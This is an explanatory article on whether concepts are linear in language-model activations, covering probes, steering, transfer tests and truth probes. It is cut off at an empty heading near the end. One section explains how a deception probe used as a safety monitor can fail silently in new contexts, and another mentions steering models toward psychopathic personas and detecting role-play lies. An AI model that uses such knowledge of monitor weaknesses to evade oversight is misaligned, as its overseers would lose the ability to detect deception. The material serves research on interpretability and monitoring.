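# Steering and Probe Transfer as Tests of Whether an Activation Direction Is Linear

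## What it means for a concept to be linear in a model's activations

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers often find a direction among those vectors that correlates with a recognisable concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable. They can measure the vectors along this direction to detect the concept, or shift them along it to change what the model writes. Whether either method works on new material depends on how the model represents the concept. Researchers usually assume that it does so "linearly", a word with several meanings that two experiments help to distinguish. Probe transfer applies a detector built in one setting to another, while steering shifts the vectors along the direction and records how the model's output changes.

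### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update to each token's vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the total at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary to compute a probability for each possible next token.

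An *activation*, written h, is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA-2 7B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers, h has 4,096 entries. A *direction* is a unit vector in the same space, claimed to correspond to a concept.

The simplest way to find one needs two sets of texts, say true statements and false ones. The researcher runs the model on both, records h at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

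mean difference = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

This *mean difference*, scaled to length one, is a candidate direction. A *probe* is a linear classifier or regression that reads the concept from the activation h without changing the model. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products to get the score w·h, and compares the score with a threshold. The weights w may come from the mean difference or from a fitting procedure such as logistic regression.

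In *steering*, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + m·d while the model runs, where d is the direction and m is the steering strength, then runs the remaining layers and measures the change in the output. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the two older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, whereas steering changes only the activations, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

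People often steer with a probe's direction, but this is risky. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a direction can predict a concept well by picking up something correlated with it, without being the direction along which the model changes most readily. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a probe's weights and a steering vector are also different kinds of object, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. If we change the units of the activations so that one entry of h becomes ten times larger, the steering vector's entry must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's weight must shrink tenfold.

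### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions dates back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single displacement represented gender. The general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space is now called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

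The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction in its activation space. This is false, because researchers have found features represented in other ways, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is that some features are directions, which no counterexample can disprove because it doesn't specify which features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and dataset it applies to.

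Whether a concept appears linear can depend on how the feature is defined. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes trained to tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The board was therefore linearly readable when the stones were labelled by player and opponent instead of by colour.

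### Two formal versions

The best-known attempt to make the hypothesis exact comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They work at the very end of the model, where h is the activation after the last layer and γ(y) is the stored vector for token y. The probability of the next token is

P(y | context) ∝ exp(h·γ(y)).

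"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something with two values that can change on its own, and specifies it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

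Their first definition concerns the word vectors. A concept has an *unembedding representation*, here written g, if γ("queen") − γ("king") and all the other differences of that kind are positive multiples of g. The link to probing follows in one step from the formula for the probabilities. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking logarithms gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α h·g, with α > 0.

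So g serves as a set of probe weights, and the score h·g is proportional to the log-odds (the log of the ratio of the two probabilities). The factor α may differ between word pairs, but the direction stays the same. This direction is cleaner than one a fitted probe would find. If the French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French would also learn to detect men, and g would not.

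The second definition concerns pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," which differ in the gender of the words the model predicts next but not in its predictions about any causally separable concept. The concept has an *embedding representation*, s, if the difference in h between any two such contexts is a positive multiple of s. Park and colleagues prove that s then has a positive product with g and a product of zero with the corresponding vector of every separable concept. This makes s suitable as a steering vector, because adding c·s to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" steadily as c grows, without changing the log-odds of "King" over "king".

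In general, g and s are different vectors. They coincide under an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues call this the causal inner product and estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tests whether concepts are linear in LLaMA-2 7B, using 27 concepts that are mostly grammatical relations and translations. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not help. The model's first choice to follow "Long live the" was "king", but adding the gender vector at the highest strength tested made "queen"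 the most probable next word and moved "king" out of the top five. The paper also finds that separable concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what this shows, and even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The theory applies to a limited range of concepts and layers. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that it requires concepts that a single pair of tokens can express. Falsehood does not fit this requirement, since no single word in "The earth is flat" expresses that the sentence is false. The restriction on layers is more serious. After the last layer, log-odds are a linear function of h by construction, so the only open question there is whether different word pairs share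 a direction. At a middle layer, the activation must still pass through many nonlinear steps, and the proofs do not apply, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Yet most of the empirical work uses middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and refusal, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28.

### Four claims

Away from the last layer, then, "the concept is linear" can mean at least four things, and one may hold without the next.

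| Claim | What it asserts | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | In the sampled activations, a plane divides the examples with the concept from those without it | Accuracy of a probe on fresh examples from the same context |
| Shared direction | The direction found in one context also works in others | Probe transfer |
| Proportionality | Position along the direction grows in proportion to the concept's value, also beyond the sampled range | A regression probe on values outside its training range; the response curve under steering |
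| Use | The rest of the model relies on that position in producing its output | Steering |

*Context* here means whatever surrounds or frames the concept, including the topic, wording, task, prompt, and earlier conversation. The *response curve* is the change in the output as a function of steering strength.

Linear separability is a weak condition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a plane can split 4,097 points in general position (no special alignment among them) according to any labels, even random ones. A perfect fit to a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence that the concept is linear. Accuracy on examples the probe has not seen is evidence, but only about the kind of example in the dataset.

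The clearest separate measurement of a shared direction comes from vision models. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether going from two to three shifts activations in the same direction for pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They paired each picture of two with a similar picture of three of the same kind, took the difference between their activations, and measured how well these differences aligned with the average difference for the same kind of picture or for another kind. A score of 1 is perfect alignment. In one model trained on labelled images, the dots direction scored 0.50 on dots and 0.04 on fingers. In SigLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, the scores were 0.68 and 0.28.

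Across 46 models, the step from two to three had a statistically detectable direction within a group in 100 per cent of cases, but a direction from one group transferred to another in only 47 per cent. For dry-to-wet the figures were 98 and 18 per cent, and for ancient-to-modern 100 and 82 per cent. Sonthalia and colleagues call a representation *locally linear* with respect to a division into groups if the linear relation holds within each group, and *fragmented* if it holds within the groups but not between them. These figures do not carry over to language models, where text may connect contexts in ways that pixels do not, but they do establish that a network can have a usable direction in every context without having one that works across them all.

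Proportionality is easy to overlook because the usual definitions of linearity don't require it. The definition that Sonthalia and colleagues test requires the step from two to three to have the same direction in every context. A stricter definition, which they call additive, also requires that step to have the same length. Neither requires the step from three to four to resemble the step from two to three, so a model could satisfy both by arranging the numbers along a curve and repeating that curve in every context.

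Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, meaning that one can decode the concept from the activation, from its *use*, meaning that the model's later computation depends on it. A probe can show only formation. Testing use requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes in the way one would expect for that concept, which is what steering attempts.

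### Points on a circle

A curved representation looks linear when the sample covers only a small stretch of it, because a small stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose a model's activation had only two numbers, and the model stored some quantity θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. A researcher collects examples with θ spread evenly from −20° to 20° and fits a linear regression to them.

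Over this range, the horizontal coordinate varies only between 0.94 and 1, and by symmetry it doesn't help predict θ. The fit therefore puts all the weight on the vertical coordinate, predicting that θ is about 58° times the height. This rule accounts for 99.997% of the variation in θ (R² = 0.99997). It would also fit new examples from the same range, since they lie on the same short arc.

Outside the range, the rule becomes less accurate, slowly at first. It gives 37° for 40° and 58° for 90°, which is the highest value it can give. Past the top of the circle the height falls again, so the point at 160° has the same height as the point at 20°, and the rule gives 19.8° for both. The two points can still be told apart in the activations by their horizontal coordinates, which are 0.94 at 20° and −0.94 at 160°, but not along the chosen direction.

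If the researcher had wanted to know only whether θ is positive, they would have missed the fault. The vertical direction separates positive from negative angles correctly everywhere between −180° and 180°, since all the positive ones lie in the upper half of the circle. Separability and the shared direction would both have held around the entire circle, even though proportionality failed.

The curve also causes problems for steering. Moving up by 0.1 from θ = 0, at the point (1, 0), gives (1, 0.1), which is almost on the circle at an angle of 5.7°. Moving up by 1 gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and which no value of θ produces. If the rest of the model responds to height, it will treat this point as the top of the circle, at 90°. If it responds to the angle from the centre, it will treat the point as 45°. The researcher can't tell from the data which will happen, because on the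 circle a point's angle determines its height. At 160°, even moving up by 0.1 takes the point back to about 155°, so the vector that raises θ in the sampled region lowers it here.

### Monitoring and control

To monitor a model with a direction w, you can set an alarm for when w·h crosses a chosen value. Suppose a probe learned a direction for deception from short factual answers. For the monitor to work, the same direction must hold in every context where the model will run, which may include long coding sessions that are otherwise nothing like the training examples. The model doesn't have to use the direction, because a correlate of deception is enough for as long as the correlation lasts. The monitor gives no warning when it fails, because the probe returns a number for any activation and can read 19.8° when the true value is 160°.

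Someone who controls a model by steering needs the model to use the direction, and needs to know how it responds at the strengths they plan to apply. They don't need perfect linearity. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can rely on structure that is only approximately or locally linear, as long as its effects are predictable. But *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that for concepts on curved surfaces, the right push differs from input to input, so no single vector is right for all of them.

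Local linearity can be enough for control in this sense, but the effect of steering on behaviour can still be surprising. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used mean differences to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. Within a limited range of strengths, steering shifted the log-odds of a persona-matching answer in proportion to the steering strength m. Examples of the persona in the prompt also shifted the log-odds, and the two effects added together. The same shift in log-odds can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on its starting value. For example, a shift of 2 raises a probability of 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but raises one of 50 per cent to 88 per cent. An operator who picks a steering strength on short prompts, where it seems to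 do little, may therefore find that the same strength changes the model's behaviour sharply in a long conversation. At large strengths the proportional relation broke down, and in phi-4-mini-instruct, one of the other models tested, steering had no clear effect on behaviour.

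## How to test a probe in contexts it was not trained on

A high score on a probe's own dataset is weak evidence that the model has a single direction for the concept, because a probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit even random labels. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes with 4,096 to 8,192 weights on the Llama-2 models and warned that such probes can memorise a great deal. One defence is to give the probe fewer dimensions. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, built probes that tell machine-written text from human writing. In one version, they fitted each layer's probe to only the 100 directions along which the activations vary most. A linear probe with 100 dimensions has practically no chance of perfectly fitting random labels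 on the 1,500 training texts they had per dataset.

Researchers commonly score a probe on examples held out from training. This detects whether the probe has memorised individual examples. But held-out examples from the same dataset usually share its quirks, so a probe can score well by learning those quirks instead of the concept.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed an early way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for individual words. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Many words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could score well by memorising each word's usual tag. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random tag, fixed across all its occurrences,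 and trained a new probe of the same kind on these tags. They called this a *control task*. *Selectivity* is the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags minus the accuracy of the probe trained on the random ones.

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network scored 0.1 points higher on the real tags, but it also reached 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

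Later papers criticise control tasks, in which each word always gets the same random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on the sentence, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve a control task is to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. They do contain the word's identity, which is all that determines its random tag. Instead of accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring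 the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises probes that are hard to learn.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper compares AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

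A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. When they shuffled the labels before training, the average AUROC fell to 0.488, and they take this as confirmation that the real probe detects correctness. The result does show that their procedure can't produce a good score from meaningless labels. But a probe that detects something merely correlated with correctness would also fall to chance when trained on shuffled labels. Researchers can expose such a probe only by testing it on data where the correlation no longer holds, which is why Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, base their conclusions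 on datasets unlike the ones they trained on.

### The transfer test

Testing whether a probe transfers from a *source* context to a *target* context takes five steps.

1. Choose contexts that differ in one respect. Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. A comparison between two existing datasets would have changed the style, topics and difficulty all at once.
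2. Split the data by underlying fact. If the textbook version of a question is in the training set and the patient's version is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the question. The right and wrong answers to one question should also stay on the same side of the split.
3. Fit the probe on the source. Choose the layer and any other settings with source data only.
4. Freeze everything: the weights, the threshold, and the means and spreads used to standardise the activations.
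5. Score the target examples. Record the AUROC and also the accuracy at the frozen threshold, because the two can come apart.

Repeating this with each context as the source gives a table of scores, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out scores, and the other cells hold the transfer scores. The cells on both sides of the diagonal matter because a probe may transfer from long conversations to short answers but not the reverse.

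Researchers often don't follow the third step. When Mishra and colleagues tested writing styles, they picked the best layer for each style by its score on the test examples, and found that AUROC dropped by an average of 0.095 from the textbook style to the others. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 across three rules for choosing the layer. When they tested transfer to other exams, they kept the layer chosen on MedQA.

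When standardising activations, subtracting the target's mean instead of the source's shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Dividing each entry of h by its spread in the target, however, changes the probe's relative weights, so the researcher is no longer testing the same direction.

### The ceiling and the floor

The researcher needs two comparisons to tell whether an AUROC of 0.65 in a target context is good or bad.

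The *ceiling* is the score of a new probe of the same kind, trained on the target and tested on held-out target examples. Suppose the source probe scores 0.65 on the target. If the ceiling is also 0.65, the source probe has lost nothing in transfer. If the ceiling is 0.95, the target contains a linear signal that the source probe mostly misses.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on sequences from an artificial grammar with some of its rules removed. It fits a probe for a grammatical symbol on sequences that use only the remaining rules, then tests it on sequences in which a deleted rule produces the same symbol. The probe can achieve high accuracy only if the model still represents the symbol under the deleted rule and represents it in the same way as under the remaining rules. Low accuracy could mean that either condition has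 failed. Training a second probe on the sequences with deleted rules could show which.

The *floor* is the score of a decoder that uses only features of the text, such as counts of short letter sequences. The researcher trains this decoder on the source and applies it unchanged to the target, just like the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the transfer score is no evidence that the probe found anything beyond the wording.

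The most systematic treatment of these comparisons is by an independent researcher, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper from October 2026. His floor is the best prediction possible from a declared set of simple inputs. His ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input, which no probe can exceed, however well the model represents the concept. He calls the gap between them *headroom* and reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

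share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The input ceiling measures how much of the answer is in the data, and the target-trained probe shows how much of it a linear probe can get from the activations. Garg shows why the ceiling matters with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, the model must infer how much their true effects differ from one another. When he moved to noisier data, the R² (share of variation explained) of probes for this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40. With a floor of zero, the probes recovered 84 per cent of the headroom before the change and 85 per cent after it, so the score fell because the data had become less informative rather than because the representation had got worse.

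### Published probes against their floors

Garg then computed text-only floors for four well-known sets of language-model probes. The scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies. Two values separated by a slash are for Llama-2 7B and 70B.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 |
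| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 |
| Othello board, stones labelled by colour | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, stones labelled by player | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The place probes come from Gurnee and Tegmark. Sequences of two to four letters in a place's name predict much of its location, partly because some names include a state. At world scale, the probes still recover 70 to 77 per cent of the headroom. In New York, one probe is below the floor and the other is within its margin of error, so we can't tell from their scores whether they detect a map of the city or just borough names and street numbers in the text.

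For Othello, the floor uses a record of who placed each stone and when, and ignores the rule that captured stones change colour. The linear probe for colour is less accurate than this floor. Garg also trained probes on the record and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 when he labelled stones by colour and raised it by 0.18 when he labelled them by player. This supports the earlier conclusion that OthelloGPT represents the board linearly relative to the player whose turn it is.

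The user probes came from a study in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social status. The models wrote these conversations to reveal the attribute, so word counts identify it almost as well as the probes do. When Garg trained the text decoder on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. These data can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a representation of its user.

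The share of headroom is only approximate for these language-model probes. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data don't contain. He set it to 1, which may understate how well the probes do. His floors may have the opposite effect, because a stronger text decoder would raise them.

### Diagnosing a transfer score

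Transfer has succeeded when the frozen probe comes close to the ceiling and clearly beats the floor. Quaremba and colleagues report that their probes for machine-written text worked across domains, languages and the models that generated the text, and also that probe vectors from different datasets were closely aligned. This makes a shared direction more likely than a chance overlap between two unrelated ones. However, all the tested contexts could share a correlate of the concept, and that correlate could be absent in some other context.

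AUROC can stay high while accuracy collapses when the change of context adds roughly the same vector to every activation, and so roughly the same number to every score. Suppose positive examples score 2 and negative ones −2 in the source context, with the threshold at 0. If the target context adds 5 to every score, positives score 7 and negatives 3. The ranking is still perfect, but the probe classifies every example as positive, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50 per cent. The direction has transferred and only the threshold needs refitting, which takes a few labelled examples from the target. Shifts like this can be large. For one model that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cutoff on the probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

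A shifted threshold matters more for monitoring than for studying geometry. If source and target examples arrive mixed together, no single threshold separates positives from negatives, because the source positives at 2 score below the target negatives at 3. When the two contexts are mixed in equal proportions, the AUROC is 0.75, even though it is 1 within each context. A test of the direction should therefore compute AUROC within each context, while a test of a monitor should also compute it on the mixture.

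When the AUROC is near 0.5, the researcher should first check the sample size. With 27 positive and 27 negative examples, a probe that performs at chance will score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95 per cent of tests. Bajwa and Poesio had a deception dataset of this size, and added another with 742 examples because the first was so small. If the sample is large enough, the researcher should next check the ceiling, which is the AUROC of a probe trained on the target context. If the ceiling is also near 0.5, there is no evidence that the layer represents the concept linearly in that context, so the test can't show whether the two contexts share a direction. If the ceiling is high, the source probe's direction has failed to transfer.

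To find out why a probe does worse in a new context, researchers need to change one difference at a time. The probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on MedQA had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They rewrote 100 of these questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers. The AUROC was 0.559, against 0.561 for the originals, so the format didn't explain the low score. A change of exam didn't explain it either, since the probe's score fell much less on a third set of exam questions. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they didn't test this.

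A score well below chance is more informative than a score at chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would have an AUROC of 0.9 if we reversed its sign, so it has found a signal that distinguishes the examples, but the signal is reversed in the target context. A shifted threshold can't explain this, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks the examples. In an extreme case from Garg's comparison, researchers trained truth probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller than another. The probe on the 13B version of Llama-2 was right 7 per cent of the time, and the text-only decoder was never right. When the first number is larger, the training statement is true but the test statement is false, so anything that tracks which number is larger, instead of whether the statement is true, will get the answers backwards. The 70B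 version's probe scored 55 per cent, close to chance.

### Two probes that fail on each other's data

Two contexts can share a direction even when probes fail to transfer between them. For example, suppose a model's activation has two numbers. In context A, positive examples are near (1, 1) and negative ones near (−1, −1). In context B, positive examples are near (1, −1) and negative ones near (−1, 1). The mean difference points along (1, 1) in A and along (1, −1) in B. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe along either one scores at chance in the other context. But a probe along (1, 0) separates positive from negative examples in both.

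But the first number separates positive from negative examples in both contexts. If we pool the examples from A and B, the second number cancels out of the mean difference, which then points along (1, 0) and separates them in both contexts. Data from A alone can't identify this direction, because the two numbers always agree in A. If the second number were three times as large, a probe trained on either context would score below chance in the other, but pooling would still find the shared direction.

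After a failed transfer, the researcher should train on both contexts together. Success on both does not prove that they share a direction, because a linear probe can add up two unrelated ones. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their latitude probe might be the sum of one direction for cities and another for natural landmarks. To check this, they trained on all kinds of place but one and tested on the one left out. They measured the *proximity error*, which for each place is the fraction of places whose predictions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing. For places worldwide, the average error in the 70B model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 when the kind of place being tested was left out of training. The same test on the dates of songs, films and books gave a larger rise, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the predictions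 were still in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the errors to an offset, the graded version of a shifted threshold, since the different kinds of work are not spread evenly over time.

Training on a mixture can also help simply because the mixture includes the hard cases. When Mishra and colleagues trained on all four writing styles, AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and fell by at most 0.03 on the textbook style. Mixing helped most with the style that transferred worst. But overall, the mixed probe did about as well as a probe trained only on the patients' style, with an average AUROC across all four styles of 0.729 compared with 0.728.

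### Holding out a range

For a concept that comes in degrees, such as latitude or date, a random split is an especially weak test. Suppose a model only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A regression probe could add up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude. It would then place everything at the centre of its country and get a high R² on held-out places, although the geometry would come entirely from the labels.

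Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one block of data out of training at a time: one country, US state or New York borough for places, and one century, decade or year for dates. A probe built from country labels has no information about a country left out of its training data. These are the average proximity errors for the 70B model.

| Dataset | Block in the training data | Block held out |
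|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Performance barely dropped for the date probes. It dropped much more for the place probes but stayed well above chance, except in New York, where the result agrees with Garg's finding about names. The probes tended to put an unseen country or state in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that the model might still use a hierarchy of binary features that don't follow national borders.

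Most of these blocks lie in the middle of the range. A probe trained on the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries has to interpolate to reach the sixteenth, which works as well on a smooth curve as on a straight line. Quaremba and colleagues trained the machine-text probes to separate human from machine writing and found that AI-edited texts scored higher the more they had been edited. This is evidence that the direction represents a matter of degree, but it also tests only interpolation, because the edited texts lie between the two kinds of text the probes were trained to separate.

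To test proportionality beyond the sampled range, the researcher has to hold out the most extreme values from training, such as the highest latitudes or the earliest centuries. A plot of predicted against true values would show a bend that a rank correlation can miss. For example, the probe on the circle in the previous section ranks every angle from 20° to 90° correctly, even though its predictions fall further and further below the true values.

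## Truth probes across statements, tasks and conversations

The argument over whether language models have a direction for truth began with negated statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The classifier was accurate, but it was trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The moon orbits around the Earth". Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into the statements, which reversed their truth values, and the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative statements but not in general.

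Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with linear probes and much simpler statements. Each of their main datasets uses a single template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Some datasets contain negations, and others join two statements with "and" or "or". They read the activation at the end of the statement because copying that activation from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one changed whether the model called the statement true.

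Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, a test on which Garg's text-only decoder scored at chance. The probes might have been detecting how probable the text was, so Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These did well on translations, where the true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability differ. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the statement false.

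Negation remained a problem for probes trained only on affirmative statements. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In the middle layers the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Adding the negated city statements to the training data helped mostly with other negated statements.

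Marks and Tegmark also steered with their directions. They gave the model a Spanish translation followed by "This statement is:" and added each direction to the activations of false statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones. In the 13B model, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77, or 0.85 with the negated cities included. Logistic regression directions from the same two training sets scored only 0.13 and 0.33, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. But the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and probability almost coincide in these affirmative translations, so steering them successfully is only weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

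### Why the score reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p, the statement's polarity, be +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Leaving out noise and the average activation for the topic, their model of an activation is

h = t·g + t·p·u

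where we take the vectors g and u to be perpendicular. Along g, true statements always lie on the same side. Along u, they lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated.

| Statement | t | p | t·p | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | g + u |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | −g − u |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | g − u |
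| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −g + u |

A mean-difference probe trained on the affirmative statements subtracts −g − u from g + u, which gives 2(g + u). Its direction is therefore g + u. For a negated statement, h = t(g − u), so the score is

(g + u)·t(g − u) = t(|g|² − |u|²).

If u is shorter than g, true negated statements still score higher than false ones, so the probe transfers. If they are equally long, every negated statement scores zero and the probe is at chance. If u is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. For example, with |g| = 1 and |u| = 2, true affirmative statements score 5 and false ones −5, while true negated statements score −3 and false ones 3.

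A probe trained on negated statements alone would learn the direction g − u. The cosine of the angle between the two probes is (|g|² − |u|²)/(|g|² + |u|²), which is near −1 when u is much longer than g, 0 when they are the same length, and near 1 when g is much longer. This matches the sequence Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13B model, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement helps because u then cancels out of the mean difference, as the second number did in the pooled example of the previous section.

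The meaning of u is less certain. In the table, t·p is +1 whenever the sentence names a city with its own country, whether or not it contains "not". So u could represent that Paris and France belong together, a feature Marks and Tegmark suggested and called "close association". Affirmative statements can't distinguish this feature from truth, because the two always agree in them.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares from activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on several topics. They tested the vectors on a held-out topic. The general direction had an AUROC near 1 on both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, as the formula implies. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, though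 the training data included neither. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models. A detector built on the pair was 94 per cent accurate at identifying lies that models told in role-play scenarios.

### The two components at each layer

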